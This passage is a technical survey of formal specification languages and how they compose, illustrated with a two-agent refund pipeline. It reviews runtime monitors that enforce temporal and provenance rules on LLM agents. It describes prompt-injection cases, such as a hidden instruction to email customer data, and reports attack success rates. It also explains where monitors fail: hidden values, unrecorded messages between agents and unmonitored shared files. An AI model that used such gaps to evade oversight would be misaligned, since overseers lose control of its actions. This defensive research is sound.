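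Restricting formulas to "eventually" as their only temporal operator makes it easier to decide whether a valid implication has an interpolant. The decision is then no harder than checking validity in that fragment, but some valid implications still have no interpolant.

### Quantifiers and automata as repairs

One repair is to add "there exists" to LTL, which gives *quantified LTL*. The formula "∃ flag φ" is true of a trace if some choice of the flag's truth value at each step makes φ true. The composed specification of any two components is then "∃ flag (φ1 and φ2)", and the language is closed under hiding by construction. De Giacomo and Perelli (2021) note in *Behavioral QLTL* that quantified LTL can express everything that monadic second-order logic (first-order logic with quantifiers over sets of steps) can. It therefore covers all regular properties.

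The complexity depends on how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate. On infinite traces, satisfiability with k alternations is complete for k-fold exponential space. Checking that a composed specification permits at least one run needs no alternation, so it is in PSPACE, as for plain LTL. Showing that a replacement pipeline meets the old specification takes one alternation, so it requires exponential space.

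Quantified LTL also lets the value of a flag at one step depend on what happens later. This is suitable for describing which complete runs a pipeline permits, but not for asking whether an agent could be built to choose the flag during a run, since an agent cannot see later steps. De Giacomo and Perelli define a variant for that question, in which each quantified variable depends only on the past and the present.

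The other repair is to write specifications as finite automata. As the first section noted, hiding is then easy but negation is hard. Negation needs a deterministic automaton, and making an automaton deterministic can turn n states into 2ⁿ. A runtime monitor can avoid building all these states in advance by tracking which states the nondeterministic automaton could currently be in.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) use automata for a similar reason in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*. Their verification method hides one trace of a pair, and they represent what remains as an automaton because LTL may not be able to express it.

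### Hidden numbers

All the flags so far have two values, but a hidden number can cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the intake agent's note includes a retry limit that can be any whole number. The payments agent lowers the limit by one at each retry and must not retry once it reaches zero. This requirement is a *safety property*, meaning that every violation can be seen in some finite beginning of the trace. Here, the violation occurs at the first retry after the limit reaches zero.

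With the limit hidden, the composed specification requires only that the retries eventually stop. It accepts any finite series of retries, because the limit might have been high enough to allow it. No finite part of a trace can violate this specification, so hiding the limit has turned a safety property into one that isn't. Abadi and Lamport described this effect in 1991, in their work on proving that one state machine implements another.

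If the hidden variables have finitely many values and every finite beginning of a trace has a suitable setting of the flags, then the whole trace has one too. There are only finitely many settings to consider at each length, so there must be an infinite sequence of suitable settings, each extending the one before.

A proof about the retry limit must also supply the limit at the start of the run, before the number of retries is known. Abadi and Lamport introduced *prophecy variables* for such cases, and Beutner and Finkbeiner describe them as a way to give a proof information about future events.

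Hidden numbers can also produce properties that are not regular. If a hidden counter goes up with each note, goes down with each payment and must end at zero, the visible rule is the earlier example "there are as many payments as notes". The counter-free test does not apply to such a rule.

### Temporal rules in tools for AI agents

Several recent tools check an agent's tool calls against temporal rules, most of them before the call takes effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules such as "Before" and "After" into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether the trace so far can still satisfy them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of formulas to score finished runs, block calls and supply a training reward. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao,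 Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which writes each rule as a contract with an LTL assumption and an LTL guarantee. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns a written manual into LTL and then into a game between the agent and its environment. It blocks calls that would leave no compliant run and suggests calls that make progress.

| Tool | Formula language | Trace it reads | Several agents | "An even number of payments" |
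|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Ordering rules over calls and their data, without "next" | One agent's tool calls and the tools' stored data | No | Only with help from the data, such as a stored flag |
| AgentLTL | First-order LTL with call counts and custom predicates | One agent's tool calls, arguments and results | Coordination is outside its constraint schema | Yes, with a custom "is even" predicate on the call count |
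| ContrAgent | LTL contracts, with counters compared to fixed bounds | One agent's tool calls, with inputs and results | Other agents count as environment; one predicate covers data flow between agents | Only up to a fixed cap, unless the trace carries the flag |
| MENTOR | LTL, with separate constraints on arguments | One agent's tool calls and their labelled results | No | Not in its LTL part, unless a result carries the flag |

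AgentLTL's custom predicate plays the same role here as the divisibility predicates did for whole-number amounts. It repairs one specification at a time, so if the shop moves to three instalments, somebody has to write another predicate.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. With the open model Qwen3-32B on ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 38% to 100%, and the share that also completed the task from 26% to 53%. On retail tasks in which the simulated customer pursued a forbidden goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the harmful goal in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. One such customer wanted a refund paid to a PayPal account, although the policy allowed only the original payment method or a gift card. Without Agent-C, the model tried to make the payment. The design guarantees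 the 100% score because it blocks every call that breaks the encoded rules. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have lowered the completion rate.

Blocking sometimes does harm. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models on 12 kinds of workflow and scored each run by the weighted share of constraints it satisfied. When the tool blocked a violating call with a warning but let the model override the block, five models improved, DeepSeek-V4-Flash the most (from 0.60 to 0.87). The other two, which already scored high, did slightly worse. Four models did worst when the tool ended the run after three violations of the same constraint. The models most often violated constraints on the order of calls. The score also worked as a training signal. A small model, Qwen3-4B, went from 13% to 57% correct answers on the full benchmark after training on a reward that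 gave the score half the weight.

ContrAgent's main test used written procedures from seven customer-service domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The unguarded agent completed 91% of permitted tasks but blocked only 32% of forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedure in the prompt gave 64% and 94%, and using a second language model as a judge gave 24% and 98%. Both of these methods completed fewer permitted tasks because they refused too much.

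Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks in which a tool's output contained hostile instructions. Their contracts cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so no rule about tool calls could have stopped them.

Anand and colleagues report a stricter measure, the probability that five runs of the same task all succeed. On four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark by the same group, MENTOR raised this probability for GPT-5.4 mini from 62% to 77%, from 49% to 63%, from 21% to 40% and from 34% to 61%. On banking tasks from another benchmark, the much weaker Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%. One language model translated the manual into formulas, and another turned free text into labels that the formulas can use. Either model can make mistakes that the LTL checker will not detect.

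### When the monitor sees every tool call

If the trace includes the notes and their flags, nothing is hidden, so the monitor can join the two agents' formulas with "and" without a closure failure. Nothing is hidden in the experiments above either, since each supervises a single agent and the rules refer to events that the tool records. The results are good evidence that LTL can state and enforce many rules for one agent, but they don't test whether it can specify two connected agents from the outside.

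A monitor that observes every tool call can still miss internal messages. Two agents may exchange notes as ordinary text, and an agent may keep the flag in its working memory without passing it to a tool. A monitor attached only to the payments agent observes a series of identical payments and has to check that their number is even, which plain LTL cannot express.

A monitor cannot enforce the retry limit if the limit is hidden. ContrAgent blocks a call only when no continuation of the trace could satisfy the contract, and Xiao and colleagues prove that its live verdicts agree with its verdicts on finished runs when the guarantee is a safety property and the assumption holds. The monitor can block the first retry over a visible limit, but hiding the limit makes every finite series of retries acceptable, so the monitor never has a call to block.

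The easiest remedy is often to record the missing message. If the intake agent has to pass its flag or retry limit through a tool call, the existing LTL rules work again. Where that isn't possible, the limitation is mostly in the input language. ContrAgent's contracts have equivalent finite automata, and MENTOR's game is a finite graph, so a monitor of this kind could run the two-state instalment automaton if its designers let users supply automata as well as formulas.

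## Checking rules about records, tool calls and provenance

The rules in the previous section concern the order of events. A shop also needs rules about which records must exist and about *provenance*, the record of which earlier events may have influenced an action. The clearest published case of a language that is not closed under composition comes from database research and involves rules about records.

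### Records that must exist

A *schema mapping* describes how data in one format becomes data in another. Its rules have the form "if these records exist in the source, those records must exist in the target". A rule may require a target record to contain some value without specifying which one. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues prove in *Composing Schema Mappings* that two such mappings, applied one after the other, are not always equivalent to a single mapping of the same form.

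Their example starts from a list of students and the courses they take. The first mapping copies this list and gives each student an ID number. The second produces an enrolment table with ID numbers in place of names. If Alice takes maths and art and her ID is 1234, the table must contain "1234, maths" and "1234, art". The copied list and the table that links names to IDs exist only between the two mappings, so they correspond to the internal message.

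The refund pipeline has the same structure if the intake agent opens a case for each customer who disputes a charge, and the payments agent writes a ledger that shows case numbers in place of names. With n for the customer, c for the charge and s for the case number, the rules are:

intake agent: Charge(n, c) → Copy(n, c);
intake agent: Charge(n, c) → there exists an s such that Case(n, s);
payments agent: Case(n, s) and Copy(n, c) → Ledger(s, c).

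Each rule holds for all values of the variables on its left. Outsiders see only the charges and the ledger. The composed specification says that all of a customer's charges must appear in the ledger under one case number. (The rules only require records to exist, so the ledger may contain further entries.)

The obvious attempt to write this as a single rule is

Charge(n, c) → there exists an s such that Ledger(s, c).

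This rule is too weak because it lets every charge have its own case number. A customer who disputes a coat and a hat could have the coat under case 17 and the hat under case 18. A longer rule can require any two charges of one customer to share a case number, and another can do the same for any three. The infinite list of all such rules expresses the composed specification exactly, but Fagin and colleagues prove that no finite list does.

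Suppose some finite list of rules did express the composed specification, and let m be the largest number of ledger entries that any one rule requires. Take a customer with more than m charges, and build a ledger by applying the rules mechanically, using a fresh case number whenever a rule requires an unspecified one. Each fresh number then appears in at most m entries, so no fresh number is attached to all the customer's charges. The rules could attach one case number to all the charges only by reusing a value from the original data, such as the customer's name. But that would forbid ledgers with ordinary case numbers, which the composed specification permits.

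A cap is more useful here than it was for even amounts or alternating flags. If no customer disputes more than 50 charges, the rule for 50 charges is exact, because several of its variables can stand for the same charge.

First-order logic needs no cap:

for every n there exists an s such that for every c, Charge(n, c) → Ledger(s, c).

In the rule language, "there exists" comes after all the "for every" quantifiers, so s may change with the charge. In this formula, s comes before c, so one case number must serve for all the customer's charges. An auditor can check it against the records in polynomial time.

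### Invented values that stay hidden

The difficulty arises because the intake agent creates a value, the case number, in its hidden records. Fagin and colleagues prove that if the first mapping creates no new values, a finite set of rules can always express the composition, even if the second mapping creates new values.

The proof is a substitution that a designer can do by hand. Suppose the intake agent marks a charge as eligible if the product was faulty or arrived late, and the payments agent gives every eligible charge a payment reference. Replacing "eligible" with each condition that produces it gives two rules: every charge for a faulty product has a payment reference, and so does every charge for a late one. A designer should therefore look first for values that one agent makes up and appear only in the internal message. If there are any, a finite set of rules may still exist, but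 Fagin and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can always determine if one does.

Some compositions also cannot be expressed in first-order logic. Suppose the shop has a list of pairs of conflicting cases, such as a buyer's and a seller's claims against each other. The intake agent assigns a reviewer to each case on the list. For each conflicting pair, the payments agent writes the two reviewers' names into a table. Outsiders see the list of conflicts and the table, but not the assignment. Suppose the table pairs each of three reviewers with each of the others, but never with themselves. The records then fit the composed specification exactly when the shop can divide the cases among the three reviewers so that no reviewer has two conflicting cases.

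This is the problem of colouring a map or network with three colours, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. Checking either agent's rules alone takes polynomial time when the hidden records are available. Fagin and colleagues also show that no first-order formula expresses the composed specification. Their proof uses Dawar's theorem that three-colourability can't be expressed even in a much stronger logic, so it doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about complexity. That logic can express everything that Datalog, the recursive rule language discussed below, can express, so adding recursion doesn't make the composed specification expressible.

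A richer specification language can make composition harder. If component specifications can be any first-order formulas, the hidden records can describe a complete run of a computer program. Checking the composed specification may then require deciding whether a given program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

### Second-order rules and their limits

The repair is to give the hidden choice a name. For the ledger, the composed specification becomes:

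there exists a function f such that for every n and c, Charge(n, c) → Ledger(f(n), c).

Here f(n) is the case number of customer n. It depends only on the customer, so it can't change from charge to charge. The reviewer example becomes "there exists a function f such that Conflict(x, y) → Table(f(x), f(y))", where f assigns the reviewers. These are *second-order* rules, because "there exists" applies to a function and not only to single values. Fagin and colleagues prove that the composition of any two second-order rules is also a second-order rule. They also prove that second-order rules form the smallest language that contains the original rules and is closed under "and" and composition.

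The rules must be able to test whether two values are equal. Suppose the intake agent gives every clerk an approver, and the payments agent logs each clerk's approver and puts any clerk who is their own approver on a warning list. If f(e) is the approver of clerk e, the composed specification requires Log(e, f(e)) for every clerk, and Warning(e) whenever e = f(e).

Suppose that Bob is the only clerk and the warning list is empty. A log that names Susan as Bob's approver is acceptable, but one that names Bob is not. Any second-order rule without equality that accepts the first log also accepts the second. Because the warning list is empty, a rule that accepts the first log can't require any entry on that list. It can only require entries in the log, and we can meet those requirements by choosing functions that always return "Bob".

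Checking finished records against a fixed second-order rule can be NP-complete, as the reviewer example shows. Producing compliant records takes only polynomial time in the amount of input data, because the program can treat f(n) as a new value and fill in whatever the rules require. *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings* (Arenas, Pérez and colleagues, 2009) reports that for some pairs of mappings, every second-order composition is at least exponential in the size of the mappings.

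Closure fails again when the hidden data must satisfy its own constraints. Arenas, Fagin and Nash (2011) study *keys* in *Composition with Target Constraints*. Keys are constraints such as "each customer has only one payout account". Suppose the intake agent must copy every payout account it receives into a table with this key. If a customer has two accounts, no valid table exists, so the pipeline permits no output. A second-order rule cannot express this because it always permits some output. In this case the designer can put the key on the visible input.

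That remedy does not always work. In a refund version of their harder example, the shop has a list of links between customer accounts, such as a shared card. The intake agent gives each account one hidden group label, and the constraints require linked accounts to have the same label. The payments agent holds a refund if the account has the same label as a known fraudster. The pipeline must therefore hold the refund of any account connected to a known fraudster by a chain of links of any length. Arenas, Fagin and Nash prove that no second-order rule is enough for such a pair of mappings, even with arbitrary further constraints on the visible input and output. Their proof uses the fact that the rules depend only on data within a fixed distance of an account, and a long enough chain extends beyond that distance.

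Their repair allows equations on the right-hand side of a rule. The composed specification can then require a labelling f such that linked accounts have equal labels and a refund is held if f gives its account the same label as a fraudster. With suitable constraints on the output data, this larger language can express the composition of any finite sequence of mappings that have keys and certain other common constraints.

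*Goal-Driven Query Answering over First- and Second-Order Dependencies with Equality* (Tsamoura and Motik, 2025) describes the first implementation of the procedure that fills in records for second-order rules with equality. Tsamoura and Motik found no public benchmark for such rules, so they wrote their own generator. Their method works backwards from a query and skips rules that cannot affect the answer, which sometimes made it orders of magnitude faster than filling in every record.

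### Rules about single tool calls

Policies for AI agents have the same problem with long chains. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to email other customers' details to an outside address. The intake agent copies the instruction into the case note, and the payments agent carries it out. The shop wants to forbid any external email that untrusted input has influenced, no matter how many steps separate the two.

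Many policy languages for agents check one call at a time. A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) has a triggering event, conditions, and an action to take. For example, when an agent starts a financial transaction above some amount, the user has to confirm it. *Progent* (2025) restricts which tools an agent may use and with which arguments. Such languages suit a cap on refunds or a list of permitted email addresses. But an email's text and recipient do not always show what influenced it, and the same email may be harmless in one run and a leak in another.

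A designer could add rules that look back a fixed number of steps. One rule would block an email that depends directly on untrusted input, another would block an email that depends on it through one intermediate message, and so on up to k steps. None of these rules would block an attack that passes through one more message than the longest rule covers.

No other rule that examines at most k events and the direct links between them does better. Suppose one run has two long, separate chains of messages, one leading from an untrusted web page to an external email and the other from the shop's own price list to an internal memo. In a second run, the web page leads to the memo and the price list leads to the email. If the chains are long enough, any k events in either run have an exact match in the other, so the rule treats the two runs alike, even though it should block only the email that came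 from the web page.

Progent can change its policy during a run, for instance to forbid external emails after the agent reads an untrusted page. That rule is about the order of events, like those that LTL-based tools check, so it would also block emails unrelated to the page. Progent can use a language model for these updates, with one prompt to decide whether a tool's result calls for a policy change and another to write the new policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an attacker would have to get past both prompts, but that the defence still depends on the model to filter out malicious instructions.

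### Recursion and the event graph

*Datalog*, a rule language first developed for database queries, can follow chains of any length because a rule may refer to its own conclusion:

Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e);
Tainted(e) if DependsOn(e, d) and Tainted(d);
Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a).

The second line passes the label "tainted" from any event d to every event e that depends on it. The program applies the rules until they yield nothing new. This always ends because there are finitely many events, and for a fixed policy it takes polynomial time in the number of recorded facts. If a log already listed every indirect influence, a one-line rule would be enough, but another program would have to do the recursion to produce that list.

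Datalog also composes well when no agent invents values. If one set of Datalog rules determines the intake agent's records from its input, and another determines the payments agent's records from those, the two sets together determine the final records. The intake agent's hidden records become intermediate definitions, like "tainted" above, and nobody has to observe them.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog in a runtime monitor called FORGE. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results in an *event graph*, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A language model's message depends on everything in the history it was given, and a tool's result depends on the call that produced it. The graph covers several agents at once and distinguishes events that influenced an action from those that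 only happened earlier.

Before an agent's action takes effect, FORGE waits until the graph contains everything the action may depend on. It then adds facts about the action's arguments and the user the agent is acting for, and evaluates the policy. If the rules yield "deny", FORGE blocks the action and sends the agent the reason. If they yield only "allow", the action goes ahead, and if they yield neither, a default applies. Rules may use "not", for example to deny a protected call that has no approval. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor.

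FORGE guarantees that no action denied by the policy takes place, provided that it intercepts every relevant action before the action has any outside effect and that the facts in its graph are accurate. Extra arrows in the graph only lead to more blocking, but a missing arrow can let an attack through. If the agents share a file that FORGE does not monitor, the graph will not show what passes between them through that file. The guarantee does not cover the policy itself. FORGE can use a language model to translate a written policy into Datalog, and the translation may omit or misrepresent a condition.

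### What FORGE blocked, and at what cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks in which tool outputs may contain hostile instructions. The agent was GPT-4o, and each setting had five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In every setting below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

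| Defence added to the repeated request | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of allowed tools, chosen by a language model | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with an information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked the harmful call. Without those, the attack success rates for the two FORGE policies are 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks affected only the agent's final text reply, which FORGE did not monitor in this test.

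The information-flow policy forbids consequential actions once untrusted content is in the agent's context, and it blocked more than half of the tasks. Such a blanket rule would be useless for refunds, since a customer's message influences every legitimate payment. The provenance policy checks more specific conditions, such as whether the user requested this effect and whether the recipient came from an acceptable source. A shop could likewise allow a payment influenced by a customer's message, as long as the amount comes from the order database and the money returns to the original card.

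The simple list of allowed tools stopped most of the successful attacks and preserved more ordinary tasks than either FORGE policy. The argument for recursion is therefore strongest where a remaining attack rate of 3% is too high, or where the harmful call uses a tool that the task also needs.

The multi-agent test used MALADE, a system in which several agents look for links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent was allowed to query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels only if it had obtained a supervisor's approval in the same session and was acting for a user with the right role. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. They gave the correct answer in every trial in both conditions. With FORGE, the mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, because agents had to request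 approval and try again after FORGE blocked them. The test is small, but its rule does depend on events involving more than one agent. Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with other tools and found that AgentSpec and Progent enforce their rules reliably but support neither recursive rules nor dependencies between agents.

Enforcement with FORGE sometimes helped agents complete simulated customer-service tasks. The average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop, where the rules tracked each order's original payment method across calls. The gains varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse with FORGE in both domains.

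Even a complete event graph shows only that one event may have influenced another. Checking that a secret makes no difference to what outsiders see (noninterference) requires comparing several possible runs. The next section covers this.

### Abilities that are dangerous only together

FORGE's main example blocks an external email only if untrusted input has influenced it and it carries sensitive data. When a condition requires several things at once, two agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for *capabilities*, the things an agent can do. Rules state which capabilities together make another one available. An agent is safe if repeatedly applying the rules to its capabilities never yields a forbidden one.

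Spera's example has three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, and one rule, under which u1 and u2 together give f. f is forbidden. An agent with only u1 or only u2 is safe, but the two agents together can reach f. In the refund pipeline, u1 might be the ability to change a customer's payout account and u2 the ability to issue refunds. Together they let someone send a refund to their own account.

Two agents can each meet the requirement "cannot reach f" when the pair does not. This is a failure of preservation, not closure, because the language can still describe the pair exactly by listing both agents' capabilities and applying the same rules. The failure can happen only if some rule has more than one condition. If every rule had only one, anything the pair could reach would already be reachable by at least one agent alone.

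Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that logicians and security researchers have long known the effect. The theorem shows that checking each agent's safety separately is not enough. But Spera goes too far in claiming that better component design cannot fix the problem. The shop can choose one set of capabilities that is safe as a whole and require every agent to stay within it. Any combination of such agents is then safe, although the restriction also rules out some harmless pairs.

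Two further claims in the paper are wrong. Spera claims that each added capability brings diminishing returns, and uses this to derive a guarantee for adding capabilities greedily. But in the three-capability example, adding u2 to an agent with no capabilities gains one capability, while adding it to an agent with u1 gains two. Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, and so probably intractable. But a program can decide this quickly by applying the rules to the set and then to the set with each member removed in turn.

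Rules with several conditions are common in practice. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public tool-use benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities jointly. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure does not measure how often dangerous combinations occur.

To restore the check, a designer needs to know more about each agent than that it is "safe". If each team publishes its agent's full list of capabilities, a program can merge the lists and apply the rules in time proportional to the size of the rule set. A dangerous combination that nobody has listed will still pass. A shop that needs both abilities in one pipeline can't ban the pair, but it can restrict how the agents use them. For example, a Datalog rule over the event graph can deny any refund to a payout account that was changed because of a message in the same case.

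## Checking requirements about secrecy and information flow

Suppose the shop's fraud team sends the intake agent confidential alerts about some customers, and the shop doesn't want customers to find out whether there was an alert about them. In one run, an alert arrives and the refund takes three days. That run alone doesn't show whether the customer can tell there was an alert. The customer can infer it from the delay if refunds without an alert always arrive the same day, but not if they sometimes take three days too.

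The requirement concerns the whole set of runs that the pipeline can produce. McLean (1994) gives a short proof in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that no condition on single runs can express it. A pipeline that can produce every conceivable run keeps the secret, because whatever the customer sees is compatible with any alerts. If such a condition existed, every conceivable run would therefore have to satisfy it. But then every pipeline would satisfy it, including one that reveals the secret by copying each alert into its next message to the customer.

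An LTL formula is a condition on single runs, so LTL cannot express the requirement. Automata and hidden flags don't help, because they also apply to only one run at a time. Requirements on sets of runs are called *hyperproperties*.

By the same argument, a team can break secrecy by replacing a component with one that has fewer possible behaviors. If the shop makes refunds that have no alert always arrive the same day, the three-day delay now reveals the alert. This happens even though every run of the new pipeline was already possible in the old one.

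### Noninterference and generalised noninterference

*Noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, applies to systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, describe it as follows: if one removes all the secret inputs, the public outputs stay the same. In symbols, for every input sequence w:

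public outputs of w = public outputs of (w without its secret inputs).

Agents built on language models can usually respond to the same input in several ways. Daryl McCullough's *generalised noninterference* (GNI) covers such systems. Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, write it as

∀σ1, σ2 ∈ Σ ∃σ ∈ Σ (σ|L = σ1|L and σ|HI = σ2|HI).

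Here Σ is the system's set of runs, σ|L is everything public in the run σ, and σ|HI is its sequence of secret inputs. The formula means that whatever the customer can see in one run is also possible with the alerts of any other run.

GNI depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If refunds take three days in 99% of cases with an alert and 1% of cases without one, the pipeline can satisfy GNI even though a delay is strong evidence of an alert.

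### Two agents that leak only when connected

McCullough found that two systems can each satisfy GNI when the connected system does not. Brackin and colleagues, who include McCullough, give an example that fits the refund pipeline. (They state it for "deducibility security", which in their version makes the same demand as the formula above.)

Suppose the two agents can send each other confidential messages about a case at any time. After the intake agent closes the case, each agent prints a check digit on the customer's receipt. The digit is 0 if the total number of confidential messages the agent has sent and received is even, and 1 if it is odd. A fraud alert counts as a message that the intake agent has received.

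Each agent satisfies GNI on its own. However many alerts the intake agent has received, it may or may not send one more message before closing the case, so either digit is possible. The payments agent can adjust its digit in the same way.

The table follows two runs of the connected system. Each pair of numbers gives the intake agent's count and then the payments agent's.

| Event | Run without an alert | Run with one alert |
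|---|---|---|
| The fraud team sends the intake agent an alert | (does not happen) 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The intake agent sends the payments agent a message | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| The payments agent replies | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| The intake agent closes the case | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Digits on the receipt | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Every message between the agents raises both counts by one, so the digits match exactly when the number of alerts is even. GNI requires a run that combines the first receipt with the second run's single alert, but no such run exists.

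This is a failure of preservation: the same formula states GNI for each agent and for the pipeline, but the pipeline doesn't satisfy it.

### Restrictiveness

McCullough's remedy was a stronger property, *restrictiveness*. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes it as a property that secure systems keep when they are connected. Restrictiveness addresses a weakness of the payments agent. The agent can cancel the effect of a confidential message by sending another, but it has no time to do so if the case closes immediately after the first.

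Brackin and colleagues define restrictiveness for state machines. Two states are equivalent if they differ only in secret information, and two sequences of events are equivalent if they contain the same public events in the same order. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

- It accepts every input in every state.
- If some inputs can take it from one state to another, then equivalent inputs can take it from any equivalent state to one equivalent to the second.
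- If it can produce some outputs in one state, then in any equivalent state it can produce equivalent outputs, and the resulting states are again equivalent.

In a restrictive system, therefore, a secret input alone can never change the public part of the state. The public part of the payments agent's state includes whether its count is odd or even, because that determines a later public output. A confidential message changes whether the count is odd or even, so the agent is not restrictive.

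The proof that connecting agents preserves restrictiveness goes through the pipeline one event at a time, starting from two equivalent states. If one agent sends a message from the first state, it can send an equivalent sequence from the second. The other agent then receives equivalent inputs and can move to an equivalent state. This holds at every step, so the proof still works if messages later come back.

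Brackin and colleagues conclude that an untrusted component needs no verification if it may receive information only at or below its own level of secrecy and send it only to recipients at or above that level. This is useful for language models because nobody can currently prove that a model's public replies ignore a secret in its prompt. For example, an agent that reads fraud alerts may write to the fraud team but not to customers. The shop then has to verify only the components that handle both secret and public information.

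### Which connections preserve secrecy

McCullough conjectured that composition without feedback preserves noninterference, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it. They also gave a composition method that preserves noninterference with feedback. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) showed that when every component satisfies GNI, the whole system can violate it only if there is a feedback connection between two of them.

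The check digits illustrate the theorem. Suppose the payments agent sends its confidential messages to an auditor instead of to the intake agent. The payments agent can then change its own count without changing the intake agent's, so every pair of digits is possible whatever the alerts are.

McLean compared GNI with three other properties. *Separability* requires that the public events of any run can occur with the secret events, including outputs, of any other run. *Noninference* requires that deleting all secret events from a run leaves a possible run. *Generalised noninference* requires only that, for every run, there is one with the same public events and no secret inputs. The table covers these properties and restrictiveness, and shows which ones a connected system has whenever both components have them.

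| Property | Side by side | In series | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised noninterference (GNI) | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Generalised noninference | Yes | Not always | Not always |

McLean's paper lists generalised noninference (as distinct from GNI) as preserved when components are composed in series, but *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) reports this as a mistake. For example, suppose the intake agent confidentially tells the payments agent "all clear" whenever there is no alert, and otherwise sends nothing. After an "all clear", the payments agent refunds to the card; otherwise it chooses between the card and a voucher. Each agent satisfies generalised noninference because it can still produce everything the customer might see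 without secret inputs. But in the pipeline, a customer who receives a voucher knows that there was an alert.

Noninference and separability, the two simplest properties preserved under feedback, are often too strict. Zakinthinos and Lee describe a system that does nothing but record public events in a confidential journal. It reveals nothing to the public, but it violates noninference because deleting the journal entries from a run leaves a run the system can't produce. It also violates separability because the journal has to match the public events. Any organization with a confidential audit log would have this problem.

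McLean explains why feedback is harder than a series connection. Under GNI, each component has a suitable alternative run. In series, the second component only has to accept what the first one sends in its alternative run. With feedback, the first must also accept the replies, and there may be no pair of alternative runs that fit together in both directions. For another of McCullough's examples, McLean calculated that two components that each leak nothing, if they process secret inputs fast enough, leak about a sixth of a bit per use when connected.

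Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, derives many of these results from one lemma. It concerns *corrections*, the changes to other events that make a run possible again after someone inserts or deletes a secret event. In the check-digit example, an extra confidential message is a correction. The two components may not use the same events for corrections, and one of these conditions must hold:

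- Neither component's corrections affect the other.
- Corrections in one component affect the other, but not the reverse, and the affected component can absorb an extra secret event without ruling out anything the public might see.
- Corrections have effects in both directions, and both components can absorb extra secret events. For each public event they share, at least one component can do so even immediately before that event, without a correction in between that involves the other component.

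Mantel counts four conditions, because the second covers either direction. The check-digit agents fail all of them because their corrections are messages to each other, and neither agent can absorb an extra confidential message just before the case closes. Mantel also uses the lemma to find a composable property weaker than "forward correctability", which an earlier paper had described as the weakest of its kind.

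### Logics that compare several runs

HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced, can state these requirements. It puts "for all runs" and "there is a run" in front of an LTL formula that can refer to several runs at once. With "in" and "out" for the public inputs and outputs, noninterference becomes

∀π ∀π′ (G (in_π ↔ in_π′) → G (out_π ↔ out_π′)).

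To check this formula, a tool can run two copies of the system and look for a difference, as *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains. GNI also needs "there is". If "public" stands for all public events, it has the form that Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics*, give for independence between a secret and a public value:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G ((alert_π ↔ alert_π″) and (public_π′ ↔ public_π″)).

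Neither formula mentions the case note, so hiding it doesn't affect whether HyperLTL can state the requirement. A designer who has a finite model of the whole pipeline can test the requirement directly with the model-checking algorithm of Clarkson and colleagues.

The designer can get the exact composed specification of two agents by joining their LTL specifications with "and", but this doesn't work for HyperLTL specifications, because connecting the agents removes runs. Each agent can perform only the runs that the other can match, and the set of runs that remain may no longer satisfy its formula, as happened with GNI in the check-digit example.

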